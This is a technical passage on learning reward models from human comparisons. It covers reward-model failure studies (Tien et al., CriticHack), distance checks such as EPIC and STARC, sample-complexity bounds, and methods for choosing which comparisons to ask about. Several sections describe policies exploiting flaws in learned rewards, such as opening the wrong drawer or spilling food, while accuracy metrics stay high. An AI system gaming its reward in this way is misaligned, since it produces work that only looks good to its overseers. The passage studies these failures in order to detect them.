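Tien and colleagues tested this by removing nuisance features from the input. In Reacher, 8 of the 13 input numbers are nuisance features, such as joint angles and velocities. The policy improved almost linearly as more of these features were removed. Because the researchers changed the inputs themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that the features caused the failure. In Feeding, removing nuisance features did not help, as one would expect from the signed-distance error.

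They also simulated four kinds of imperfect judge, one at a time:

- one who chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better run;
- one who gives less weight to the earlier parts of a run;
- one who skips pairs in which both runs are poor;
- one who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

Policies became much worse while test accuracy stayed high. With the random chooser and with the judge who skips pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models that had 98.5% accuracy and were trained on less data. The random chooser mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, but adding more data with the same error rate seemed to make the policy worse.

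In another test on Feeding, the reward model couldn't observe what happened to the food. Success dropped from 97.3% to 4.0% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward couldn't observe the food either, but it succeeded in 99.0% of runs. A policy can therefore do a task well without some information that the reward model needs for learning what the judgements are about. The 97.3% success rate is far above the 60.3% in the main results, which suggests that Feeding results vary a lot with the setup or random seed.

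Larger reward models weren't reliably better. Extra capacity helped steadily only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the same amount of data, some extra capacity helped, but the largest network did worse than the smallest.

In Itch Scratching, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model's inputs contained all the information needed to detect a scratch, but more data, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of nuisance features didn't produce a policy that scratched. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that the network settles on simple correlations that hold throughout a run before it finds a rule that combines several conditions. A developer can add such an input only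 if they already know what the judges are looking for.

### Two remedies that failed

Since the policies had moved into states that the training data lacked, Tien and colleagues tried penalising them for leaving those data. They trained a classifier to distinguish the training data from the behaviour of an optimised policy, used it to estimate the KL divergence, and subtracted a multiple of the estimate from the learned reward. They tried multiples from 0.01 to 10, but none helped, and performance got worse. The classifier stayed fixed during policy training, so the policy could exploit its errors as well as those in the learned reward. The KL penalty for language models is less exposed to this problem because the developer can calculate it without a classifier, from the probabilities that the policy and the model it started from assign to an answer.

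The other remedy was to collect new comparisons. In each round, Tien and colleagues took ten runs of the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original runs, and briefly retrained both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the test error was still very low and the policy was still poor. This is surprising because the new labels covered the behaviour that the reward model had overrated. The reward model's errors may have persisted because each round only fine-tuned the old model. Tien and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. The choice of comparisons may also matter. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, by Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, reports less confusion on a small benchmark when the model's uncertainty guides which comparisons to request.

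### How far the result carries

A formula supplied all the labels in these experiments, the largest reward models had only four layers of 256 units, and the main results average three training runs. The learned reward also improved with more data in one task, HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot runs forward. The true reward there depends almost entirely on the robot's speed, which the reward model receives as an input. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward was higher for the new, worse policy than for the good one, as in the other tasks. With 7,140, it was about equal for the two. With 52,326, it was correctly higher for the good policy (816) than for the new one (191). The new policy still performed poorly, this time because of the reinforcement-learning algorithm rather than the learned reward.

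Even this result depends on how the developer collects the data. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) also used HalfCheetah, but gathered comparisons while the policy was training. They then froze the reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch. When the original policy trained longer between rounds of comparisons, it performed better, but the new policy performed worse. They attribute this to a lack of bad runs in the comparisons. A well-trained policy produces mostly good runs, so the reward model doesn't learn enough about bad ones to guide an untrained policy. Tien and colleagues avoided this problem by adding random actions to the expert's runs.

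The failure also occurs in larger networks. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores a robot's camera images against an instruction. The robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. Training on Robometer's scores raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but also raised the share of runs in which it failed and opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own signal raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with Robometer and to 10.0% with the simulator's signal.

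Both of the usual checks would have missed this. The success rate rose, and Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 53.9%, close to chance. But these made up only 17% of failures. The rest were easy to recognise because the robot had made little progress, and Robometer scored successes above them 91.4% of the time. This raised the weighted average to $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$.

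This failure is milder than the spinning arm, since the robot did get better at its task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a more complete failure, in which a vision-language model scored a robot's attempts at a nut-assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. Reward models for language models have their own spurious cues and tests, which are covered later.

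### Checks beyond held-out accuracy

These studies provide six further checks. Only EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions, requires the true reward as a formula, but most of the others require someone who can recognise good behaviour.

| Check | What it requires | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the learned reward of the new policy and a good one | A policy or demonstrations known to be good | After optimisation |
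| Train another policy on the frozen reward | Someone to judge its behaviour | After optimisation |
| Look for influential inputs, then change them by hand | Knowledge of which inputs should matter | Before optimisation |
| Measure the EPIC distance on training data and on the policy's behaviour | The true reward | Before and after |
| Estimate the KL divergence between the two | Samples of each | After optimisation |
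| Score the starting policy's failures by type | A few hundred labelled runs | Before optimisation |

The easiest check is to compare the new policy with a good one. If the learned reward is higher for the behaviour that people consider worse, the reward model is wrong. If it is lower, the reward model could still be wrong, because a stronger algorithm might find other behaviour that the model scores too highly.

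**Training another policy** on the reward model can reveal gaps that the original policy never encountered. McKinney and colleagues tried this in a small two-room grid, where the original policy mostly stayed in one room. Reward models sometimes gave high scores to states in the other room, which the data barely covered, and some new policies went there. Averaging five reward models removed these failures, although it had made almost no difference to the original policy.

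**Looking for influential inputs.** A saliency map shows how strongly the score responds to a small change in each input, $\partial r/\partial x_i$. Tien and colleagues identified velocity as an influential input in Reacher by combining this sensitivity with the range each input covered during a run. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) recommends using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by editing the inputs, which amounts to an intervention on the reward model. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, which it covers on arrival. The map suggested that the learned reward depended only on whether a goal was visible. When the researchers deleted the goal from the image, the model gave nearly the full reward, although the agent had not reached the goal.

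A wrong rule doesn't always lead to a bad policy. When Michaud and colleagues added a second goal, the reward model's outputs changed completely, but a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation failed to reveal spurious cues that the user didn't already suspect. The maps also sometimes highlighted cues the model didn't use.

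**Measuring the distance to the true reward.** *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, a measure of the distance between reward functions, because watching a policy tests the reward in only one environment. Suppose a user ranks three outcomes A, B, C, and the reward model ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A and looks perfect until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C, the user's last choice.

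Two rewards can look different and still have the same optimal policies. This happens if one is a positive multiple of the other, or if they differ by a term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\Phi$ assigns any number to each state. Such a term pays the policy for entering a state and charges it for leaving again. EPIC ignores both kinds of difference. It first converts each reward to

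$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are randomly drawn states and actions, and the averages cancel $\Phi$. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a sample of steps, and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, once on the reward model's training data and once on the behaviour of optimised policies. The correlations in brackets follow from the formula.

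| Reward model | On training data | On policy behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
| Larger network | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |
| Perfect labels | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.130 (0.97) |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 (0.96) | 0.164 (0.95) |
| Food visible | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.309 (0.81) |
| Food hidden | 0.684 (0.06) | 0.699 (0.02) |

The reward learned by the larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data, but unrelated to it on the behaviour that optimisation produced. Tien and colleagues see the same reversal with noisy labels, although the correlations there differ by only about 0.02, which is weak evidence from three runs. When the food was hidden, the learned reward was already far enough from the true reward on the training data to serve as a warning.

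The measured distance between two rewards depends heavily on the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward identical to the true one except at a spot behind a wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random behaviour and almost zero on an expert's, because neither went near the spot. On a mixture of the two, which reached more places, the distance was 0.397. A small distance limits how much worse the resulting policy can be, but only loosely. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of +1 or −1 per step, a distance of 0.13 allows a loss of at least 208, even though no two policies can differ by more than 200.

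The conversion step can also mislead, because it combines states at random and so evaluates the learned reward on physically impossible steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect in Reacher. EPIC placed a reward learned from comparisons closer to the truth than one fitted directly to reward values (0.165 against 0.182), but the policies trained on them earned 32.8 and 82.3 respectively. The paper's own measure, DARD, uses a model of the environment to stay near possible steps, and it ranked the two rewards correctly. DARD works badly where neighbouring steps all earn nearly the same reward, which is common for robots that act at very short intervals.

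*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that EPIC doesn't limit the loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve in a given environment, and proposes a family of distances that does. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. Without a known true reward, a developer can still measure the distance between two reward models, but if both learned from the same comparisons, the distance may be small because both rely on the same spurious cue.

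A classifier can estimate how far the policy has moved from the training data. If it is trained on equal numbers of examples from distributions $p$ and $q$, its ideal log-odds that an example $x$ came from $p$ are $\log(p(x)/q(x))$, and the average of this over $p$ is the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$. Tien and colleagues, following *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), trained such a classifier on 50 runs from the training data and 50 from the new policy, then summed the KL divergences in both directions. Hiding the food raised the sum from 4.7 to 45.7, and adding the scratch indicator lowered it from 15.6 to 8.6.

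Other results don't fit the idea that worse rewards cause larger shifts. In Reacher with the largest dataset, noisy labels lowered the sum from 7.4 to 6.7. A larger shift isn't necessarily bad either, because any good policy will differ from training data that consist largely of random actions. Large values are also imprecise. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that classifiers work well up to a divergence of about 20 and are often severely inaccurate beyond it. Several of the sums in Tien and colleagues' results exceed 40, so at least one direction exceeds 20. Sums this large show that the policy's behavior differs from the training data, but the differences between them mean little.

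**Scoring failures by type.** Luo and colleagues propose a check that a developer can run before any optimisation. The developer collects a few hundred runs of the starting policy, a person or simulator sorts them into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and the reward model scores each run. If a type of failure scores higher on average than the runs it could replace, optimisation is likely to make it more common. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 and all runs averaged 0.32, so the policy could raise its reward by turning other failures into wrong-drawer failures.

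The policy determines which outcomes a failure can replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack one of two cubes, and the starting policy chose between them by position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. With the wrong cube in one position, Robometer scored wrong stacks 0.67 and right ones 0.55, and training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, the check predicted no increase in wrong stacks, and they disappeared during training. The check was correct in all nine of the paper's studies, and seven of the predictions came before training.

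The check needed 120 to 512 labelled runs, few enough for people to label by watching videos, whereas one round of policy training took 5,040 runs. But the check can only detect a type of failure that someone has already thought of and that the starting policy produces at least occasionally. If an arm spins only after a million steps of optimisation, the labelled runs would not include that behaviour.

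## How many human answers a sparse goal needs

People supply the comparisons and labelled runs used to train every reward model, so a developer needs to know how many to pay for. A goal with sparse weights can require fewer, because most features don't matter. If a goal is sparse because success is rare, it can require far more, because most answers concern failures.

### When only a few features matter

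Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one. For true weights $w$ and estimated weights $\hat w$, they measure the error over the $n$ pairs that people compared:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat w - w)\cdot\Delta\phi_i\big)^2,$$

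where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the difference in features between the two options in pair $i$. In general, the best error that any method can guarantee falls as $d/n$. If only $k$ features have a nonzero weight, it falls as $k\log(d/k)/n$.

To keep the error fixed, the number of comparisons must therefore grow in proportion to $d$ in the first case and $k\log(d/k)$ in the second. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, these quantities are 1,000 and $5\ln 200 \approx 26$, ignoring constant factors. Adding 1,000 irrelevant features doubles the first quantity but raises the second to about 30.

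The constants are large, so 26 comparisons is not a realistic estimate of how many are needed. If the weights and the feature differences have length at most 1, the proven limit on the error in this example is roughly $34{,}000/n$ for $n$ comparisons. The error cannot exceed 4 in that setting, so the limit is uninformative below about 8,500 comparisons. The ratio is more useful, and suggests a nearly fortyfold reduction in the number of comparisons needed.

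The estimator that achieves this rate fits weights to every possible set of five features and keeps the best set. There are 8.25 trillion such sets, so it only serves as a benchmark. The practical alternative is the $\ell_1$-regularised estimator, which minimises

$$\text{average loss} + \beta\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|.$$

A weight becomes nonzero only if moving it away from zero lowers the loss by more than $\beta$ per unit of weight, so features that barely improve the prediction get a weight of exactly zero. The developer doesn't have to know $k$. The theory suggests shrinking $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the error then falls at least as fast as $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. Under a further condition on the data, the error falls as $k\log d/n$, which changes the 26 in the example to 35.

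Gains on real preference data were smaller. Yao and colleagues used a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 features. The penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3% when they trained only the last layer and by 0.9% when they trained the whole network. The last layer used about 92 features after 800 comparisons and 154 after 3,200, for which the formula predicts a saving of five to seven times. The growth could mean that the goal isn't very sparse, but $\beta$ also halved between the two runs, which lets more features in.

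Sparsity also depends on how the features describe the options. If a person cares only about truthfulness, but a network spreads truthfulness across hundreds of coordinates, the weights are not sparse even though the goal is simple.

### Cues that the error measure misses

The formula measures error only along the directions in which the compared options differed. In the box example, let the true weights for size and colour be (2, 0) and the learned ones (0, 2). Every comparison has $\Delta\phi = (1, 1)$, so the error is $(-2+2)^2 = 0$ even though the learned weights are wrong. For a large blue box against a small red one, $\Delta\phi = (1, -1)$ and the squared error is 16. The rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner can distinguish a cause from a cue that always varies with it in the comparisons.

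The $\ell_1$ penalty doesn't separate these weights either, and it can favour the wrong ones. If the software recorded colour as 0 or 2 instead of 0 or 1, a colour weight of 1 would have the same effect as a size weight of 2, and the estimator would put the weight on colour because that makes the penalty smaller.

The condition behind the faster $\ell_1$ rate rules out this situation. It requires any weight change concentrated on a few features to change the predictions for the compared pairs by at least half the squared length of the weight change. For two features on the same scale whose differences have correlation $\rho$, shifting weight from one to the other changes the predictions by only $1-\rho$ times that squared length, so the condition fails if $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. In the UltraFeedback dataset, truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63, which gives a factor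 of 0.37. Requiring a smaller factor than one half would still give a guarantee, with a worse constant, but there is no guarantee at $\rho = 1$. When the condition holds, Yao and colleagues can also bound the error in the weights, which is the error that matters for new pairs.

The condition also requires each feature difference to have a mean square of at least 1/2, so with 1,000 features the squared length of the whole difference must average at least 500. The proof treats its constants as fixed, but they grow with that length.

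A related result doesn't need linear rewards. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that the share of pairs a reward model orders correctly is at least

$$\Pr(|\Delta r| \ge m) - \frac{C}{m^2\lambda}$$

for any margin $m$. Here $\Delta r$ is the true difference in reward, and $C$ depends on the complexity of the reward model and shrinks with more data. The number $\lambda$ reflects how well the comparisons connect the options. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) summarises this as a dependence on margin and connectivity. If $C$ falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, halving the connectivity quadruples the number of comparisons needed, and halving the margin multiplies it by sixteen. If people only ever compare short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones, the data may leave the value of length itself undetermined, however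 many comparisons there are.

### The fewest answers that could be enough

A simple count gives a minimum that no algorithm can beat. A series of $T$ yes/no answers can come out in $2^T$ ways, and a procedure can name only one set of features for each. To name the right 5 features out of 1,000 every time, it must distinguish 8.25 trillion sets, so

$$T \ge \log_2\binom{1000}{5} \approx 42.9,$$

which means at least 43 answers. *Group Testing* (2019), a work on finding a few defective items by testing many at once, calls this the counting bound. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) shows that it still holds if the learner chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. With 40 answers, the count allows a success rate of at most 13%.

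Errors raise the minimum. If a random tenth of the answers are wrong, each one carries at most

$$1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits},$$

so the learner needs at least 81. Close choices cost more. A Bradley-Terry judge picks the better of two options whose rewards differ by 1 only 73% of the time, which leaves 0.16 bits per answer and a minimum of about 270. These figures cover only the names of the features, not their weights.

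Inattention has a similar effect. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the information in a comparison is roughly proportional to the square of the judge's attention when the difference in reward is small. Nine comparisons at a third of full attention then provide about as much information as one at full attention, so paying for more labels from hurried judges may add little.

Whether a learner can get near the minimum depends on which questions it may ask. *Efficient active learning of sparse halfspaces* (Zhang, 2018) studies linear rules that sort examples into two classes. Its results are relevant to comparisons because a linear reward also sorts the feature difference between two options into two classes, according to which option it scores higher. The table applies the bounds to 1,000 features, of which 5 matter, with an error rate of $\epsilon = 0.01$. It omits constants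 and, in the last row, some logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Growth in labels | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores sparsity | $d\ln(1/\epsilon)$ | 4,600 |
| Searches all small sets of features | $k\ln d\,\ln(1/\epsilon)$ | 160 |
| Runs in practical time on existing examples | $k(\ln d+\ln(1/\epsilon))^3\ln(1/\epsilon)$ | 35,000 |
| Composes its own examples | $k(\ln d+\ln(1/\epsilon))$ | 58 |

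The third row is Zhang's algorithm. Its bound grows slowly with $d$, but at this size it is worse than the bound that ignores sparsity. The bound also holds only if no two features are correlated in the pool of examples, which again excludes spurious cues. A learner that composes its own examples can break the correlations, as when someone builds a large blue box. This works only if someone can make those examples and the person answering can still judge them sensibly.

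### When success is rare

Suppose that one behaviour in 1,000 succeeds and that the person sees no difference between failures. The chance that a random pair contains a success is $1 - 0.999^2 \approx 0.002$, so it takes about 500 comparisons on average to find one. There is a 5% chance that the first 1,500 comparisons contain no success. At four seconds each, 500 comparisons take about half an hour. If one behaviour in a million succeeds, the average rises to 500,000 comparisons, or about 556 hours of judging.

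Asking directly whether each behaviour succeeded gives the learner little information, because the answer is "no" 99.9% of the time and so carries about 0.011 bits on average. A yes-or-no question yields a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. If the goal is one of a million known positions on a table, the learner can ask whether it lies in the left half, keep halving the remaining area, and find the goal after 20 questions, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, the minimum rises to 38 questions. This method requires the learner to list the candidate goals and describe half of them in terms a person understands.

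Comparisons can also halve the possibilities if people judge progress toward the goal. If the goal lies on a line, asking which of two positions is closer to it reveals which side of their midpoint the goal is on. The search therefore takes many answers when people count only complete success.

Christiano and colleagues tested human and artificial judges in the racing game Enduro, where a policy acting at random rarely passes another car. Artificial judges that compared clips by the game's score gave the learner little help. Human judges rewarded any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their comparisons outperformed one trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm. The artificial judges declared a tie whenever both clips scored zero. Ties gave the reward model some information as long as they weren't too common, and they never made up a large majority, partly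 because people compared clips and not single frames.

### Starting from examples of success

Instead of waiting for the learner's first success, a developer can give it examples of the desired outcome, without showing how to reach it. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) does this with a classifier whose output serves as the reward. The method, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier to distinguish the success examples from whatever the current policy does. If the classifier were trained only once, to separate the examples from random behaviour, the policy would soon reach states that resemble neither group and that the classifier misclassifies as successes.

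This retraining also works against spurious cues. Suppose the robot's arm is beside the coaster in every example of a mug on a coaster. A fixed classifier may reward the arm's position. Once the robot puts its arm there without putting the mug on the coaster, VICE adds those images to the failure examples, and the arm's position no longer predicts success.

Fu and colleagues used 1,000 success states for a maze, 500 for a four-legged robot and 10,000 for an arm pushing an object. The fixed classifier failed on the last two tasks. With VICE, the walking robot ended an average of 0.64 from its goal, compared with 2.71 for the fixed classifier, and the pushed object ended 0.09 away, compared with 0.25. A reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere left average distances of 1.61 and 0.17. VICE probably did better than this reward because the classifier's probabilities rise as the policy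 gets closer to the goal. The walking results varied widely over the five runs.

Thousands of examples are too many for most users to provide. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reduced the number to 80 photographs per task by adding a few yes/no questions during training. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the user the recent image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success. VICE labels everything the policy reaches as a failure, including real successes, so a "yes" corrects a wrong label by adding the image to the success examples.

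| Task | Photographs | Yes/no answers | Success with answers | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 80 | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 80 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 80 | 75 | 100% | 60% |

Each rate comes from ten trials on a physical robot, after one and a half to four hours of training. The user labelled less than half a percent of the steps. When the robot asked questions but did not use VICE's automatic failure labels, the rates were 60%, 100% and 0%, so it needed both sources of labels. Singh and colleagues contrast their 25 to 75 questions with the roughly 1,000 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues needed in simulation. They note that early comparisons are hard to answer because all the behaviour may be equally bad. But the tasks differ, and the 80 photographs are human input in addition to the questions.

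### Using human answers only to guide exploration

Judging progress creates a new risk, since progress is itself only a cue. A position just behind a wall may look close to the goal and be a dead end. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, limit the damage by never training the policy on people's judgements. Their method, called HuGE, repeats four steps:

1. Ask people which of two states the robot has visited is closer to the goal, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the answers.
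2. Choose a visited state, favouring those that the model rates as close, and have the policy return to it.
3. Act at random from there, and record the states the robot reaches.
4. Treat each state reached as if it had been the goal all along, so that the recorded run becomes a demonstration of how to get there, and train the policy on it.

A wrong answer in the first step sends the robot to explore in an unhelpful place, but the demonstrations in the fourth step still correctly show how the robot got there. In simulations with a lot of added noise, learning took longer, but the policy still reached the goal. A policy trained directly on a reward from noisy comparisons could get stuck at a false peak in that reward.

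In a simulated kitchen, 109 people from 13 countries gave 2,678 labels, most of them spending less than two minutes. The policy did better with these labels than with artificial ones based on a simple reward formula, and better than in a second run with 1,670 labels from four people. On physical robots, Torne and colleagues collected about 130 labels over 20 hours for moving an object and 150 over 6 hours for drawing. These small counts exclude five demonstrations for each task. Later states in a demonstration are usually closer to the goal, so a demonstration with $n$ steps supplies $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons without further labeling. Five demonstrations of 50 steps would supply 6,375.

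When Torne and colleagues asked people less often, the policy needed fewer answers but more steps, and so more robot time. That trade-off is worthwhile in simulation but often not on a real robot. HuGE also requires someone to specify the goal as a state, which is possible when the goal is a drawing but not when it is a polite answer.

### What the query theorems add

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, separate exploration from human questions even more strictly. Their algorithm first explores the environment without any reward. It then selects a batch of recorded situations and asks a person whether the action in each was good or bad. If runs last $H$ steps, the number of questions is at most about

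$$\frac{H\,D^2}{\Delta^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $D$ is the complexity of the candidate rewards, and the person answers each question correctly with a probability of more than $1/2+\Delta$. A person who is right 80% of the time has $\Delta = 0.3$ and $1/\Delta^2 \approx 11$, while one who is right 55% of the time has $\Delta = 0.05$ and $1/\Delta^2 = 400$.

This bound doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment or the desired accuracy of the policy. Every action is either good or bad, so once the learner has identified the good ones, further accuracy requires more exploration but no more answers. In a small simulation, reaching a given accuracy took about 70 answers when the questions were chosen this way and about 200 when they were chosen at random. When success is rare, this shifts work from people to exploration, because the learner still has to find successes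 before anyone can label them.

The complexity $D$ depends partly on the eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest list of examples in which each example's reward can't be determined from the rewards of the earlier ones. For a linear reward with $d$ features, it is about $d$, since the rewards of $d$ independent examples determine all the others.

Sparse weights don't lower the dimension. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each showing a different single feature, and the reward depends on just one feature. The first 999 answers may all be "no", and the last example can still surprise the learner. Examples that combine many features could identify the right one in 10 yes-or-no questions, because $2^{10}$ exceeds 1,000. The dimension describes the worst possible list of examples, so a bound based on it may greatly overstate how many well-chosen questions the learner needs.

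*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar bound for comparisons. The learner keeps every preference function that fits the answers so far, and asks a person only if these functions disagree about the best action. In one-step decisions it asks at most about $d^2/\Delta^2$ questions, where $d$ is the eluder dimension and $\Delta$ is now the smallest gap between the best action and any other. With $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.2$, that is about 2,500 questions. If two actions are nearly tied, the bound is too large to be useful and the learner may ask at every decision, even though confusing them would do little harm.

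Recent theory addresses some of these weaknesses. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) shows that, for general classes of reward, learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as observing the rewards directly. The proof uses a more local version of the eluder dimension, because bounds based on the original version weaken when one option is so much better than the other that the answer is almost certain. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bounds the number of labels in terms of how hard the particular problem is.

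### How many labels developers have used

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists projects that used anywhere from tens to millions of labels. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. They also taught behaviours for which no reward formula existed, using 900 comparisons for a one-legged robot's backflip, 800 for running on one leg, and about 1,300 for keeping level with other cars in Enduro.

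The robot tasks have dozens of degrees of freedom. For a reward of complexity 30 and a person who is right 80% of the time, Kong and Yang's formula gives 10,000 questions per step, before constants. Christiano and colleagues needed far fewer, since the theorem covers the worst case and they needed good behaviour on only one task at a time. On most robot tasks, human comparisons were between half and fully as efficient as error-free ones, so a developer who plans with simulated judges should allow for about twice as many human labels. In the game Qbert, the policy trained on 5,500 human comparisons never passed the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

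In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) train Google's Gemma language models with an algorithm that updates the reward model and the policy as each batch of choices arrives, and uses the reward model's uncertainty to direct exploration. They report that with fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the performance of ordinary offline training on 200,000.

They also expect a million labels with the new method to match a billion with the offline method, a thousandfold gain, but this is an extrapolation. It assumes that when the new method's labels increase 50 times, from 20,000 to a million, the offline method needs 5,000 times as many to keep up, from 200,000 to a billion. The measured tenfold gain is more solid, though it combines the effects of several changes, including when the labels arrive and which answers the judges compare.

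## Choosing which comparisons to ask about

In active learning, a learner can save human effort by skipping comparisons whose outcome it can already predict. Like the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, it looks for comparisons that cause disagreement among the candidate rewards that still fit the human's answers.

### The value of one comparison

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, score a comparison by its mutual information, which is how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward weights $w$:

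$$I(w;q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w)\big].$$

Here $q$ is the person's answer and $H$ is entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a coin toss. The first term measures how unsure the learner is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the candidate rewards. The best question is therefore one that the learner can't predict but the person can answer easily.

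In the box example, suppose the weights for size and colour are equally likely to be (2, 0) or (0, 2). The last two columns of the table show the scores under two other selection rules.

| Comparison | Chance of first option under (2, 0) | Under (0, 2) | Mutual information | Volume removal | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red, small blue | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Large blue, small red | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
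| Two identical boxes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The candidates make the same prediction for the first comparison, so its answer provides no information about which candidate is right. For the second, their predictions average 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. Subtracting 0.53 bits for the person's own inconsistency leaves 0.47 bits. With weights of 6 instead of 2, the person would almost never answer inconsistently, and the answer would provide 0.98 bits, close to the maximum of 1.

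The value of repeating the question falls each time the answers agree, to 0.21 bits after one answer and 0.04 bits after two matching answers. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's score and stop when no question has a positive score. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, the learner would stop here after two matching answers.

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the learner picks one at a time. Bıyık and colleagues prove that about three times as many questions chosen this way are enough to obtain 95% of the information the best sequence would provide.

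### Volume removal, disagreement and batches

Volume removal is an older rule meant to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible. Its score is $1 - \sum_q \bar P(q)^2$, where $\bar P(q)$ is the average predicted chance of answer $q$. The score is highest when the average prediction is 50%, whether the candidates disagree or are all unsure. Two identical boxes therefore score as high as the question that separates size from colour. Bıyık and colleagues prove that identical options always reach the maximum, and argue that the rule works in practice only because the search for questions usually stops at another local optimum.

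They tested both rules on people, 15 in two simulations and 12 with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule. People found the mutual-information questions easier in all three tasks, and in both simulations they preferred the resulting behaviour. The mutual-information questions were only slightly easier than random ones, judging by how many mistakes simulated users made.

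A third rule, suited to neural networks, is to train several reward models on the same answers and pick the pairs where their predictions have the largest standard deviation. This is simple to compute, but it doesn't account for how hard the question is for the person. Predictions of 0.30 and 0.70 have the same standard deviation as 0.59 and 0.99, but the person's answer would provide 0.12 bits of information in the first case and 0.21 in the second.

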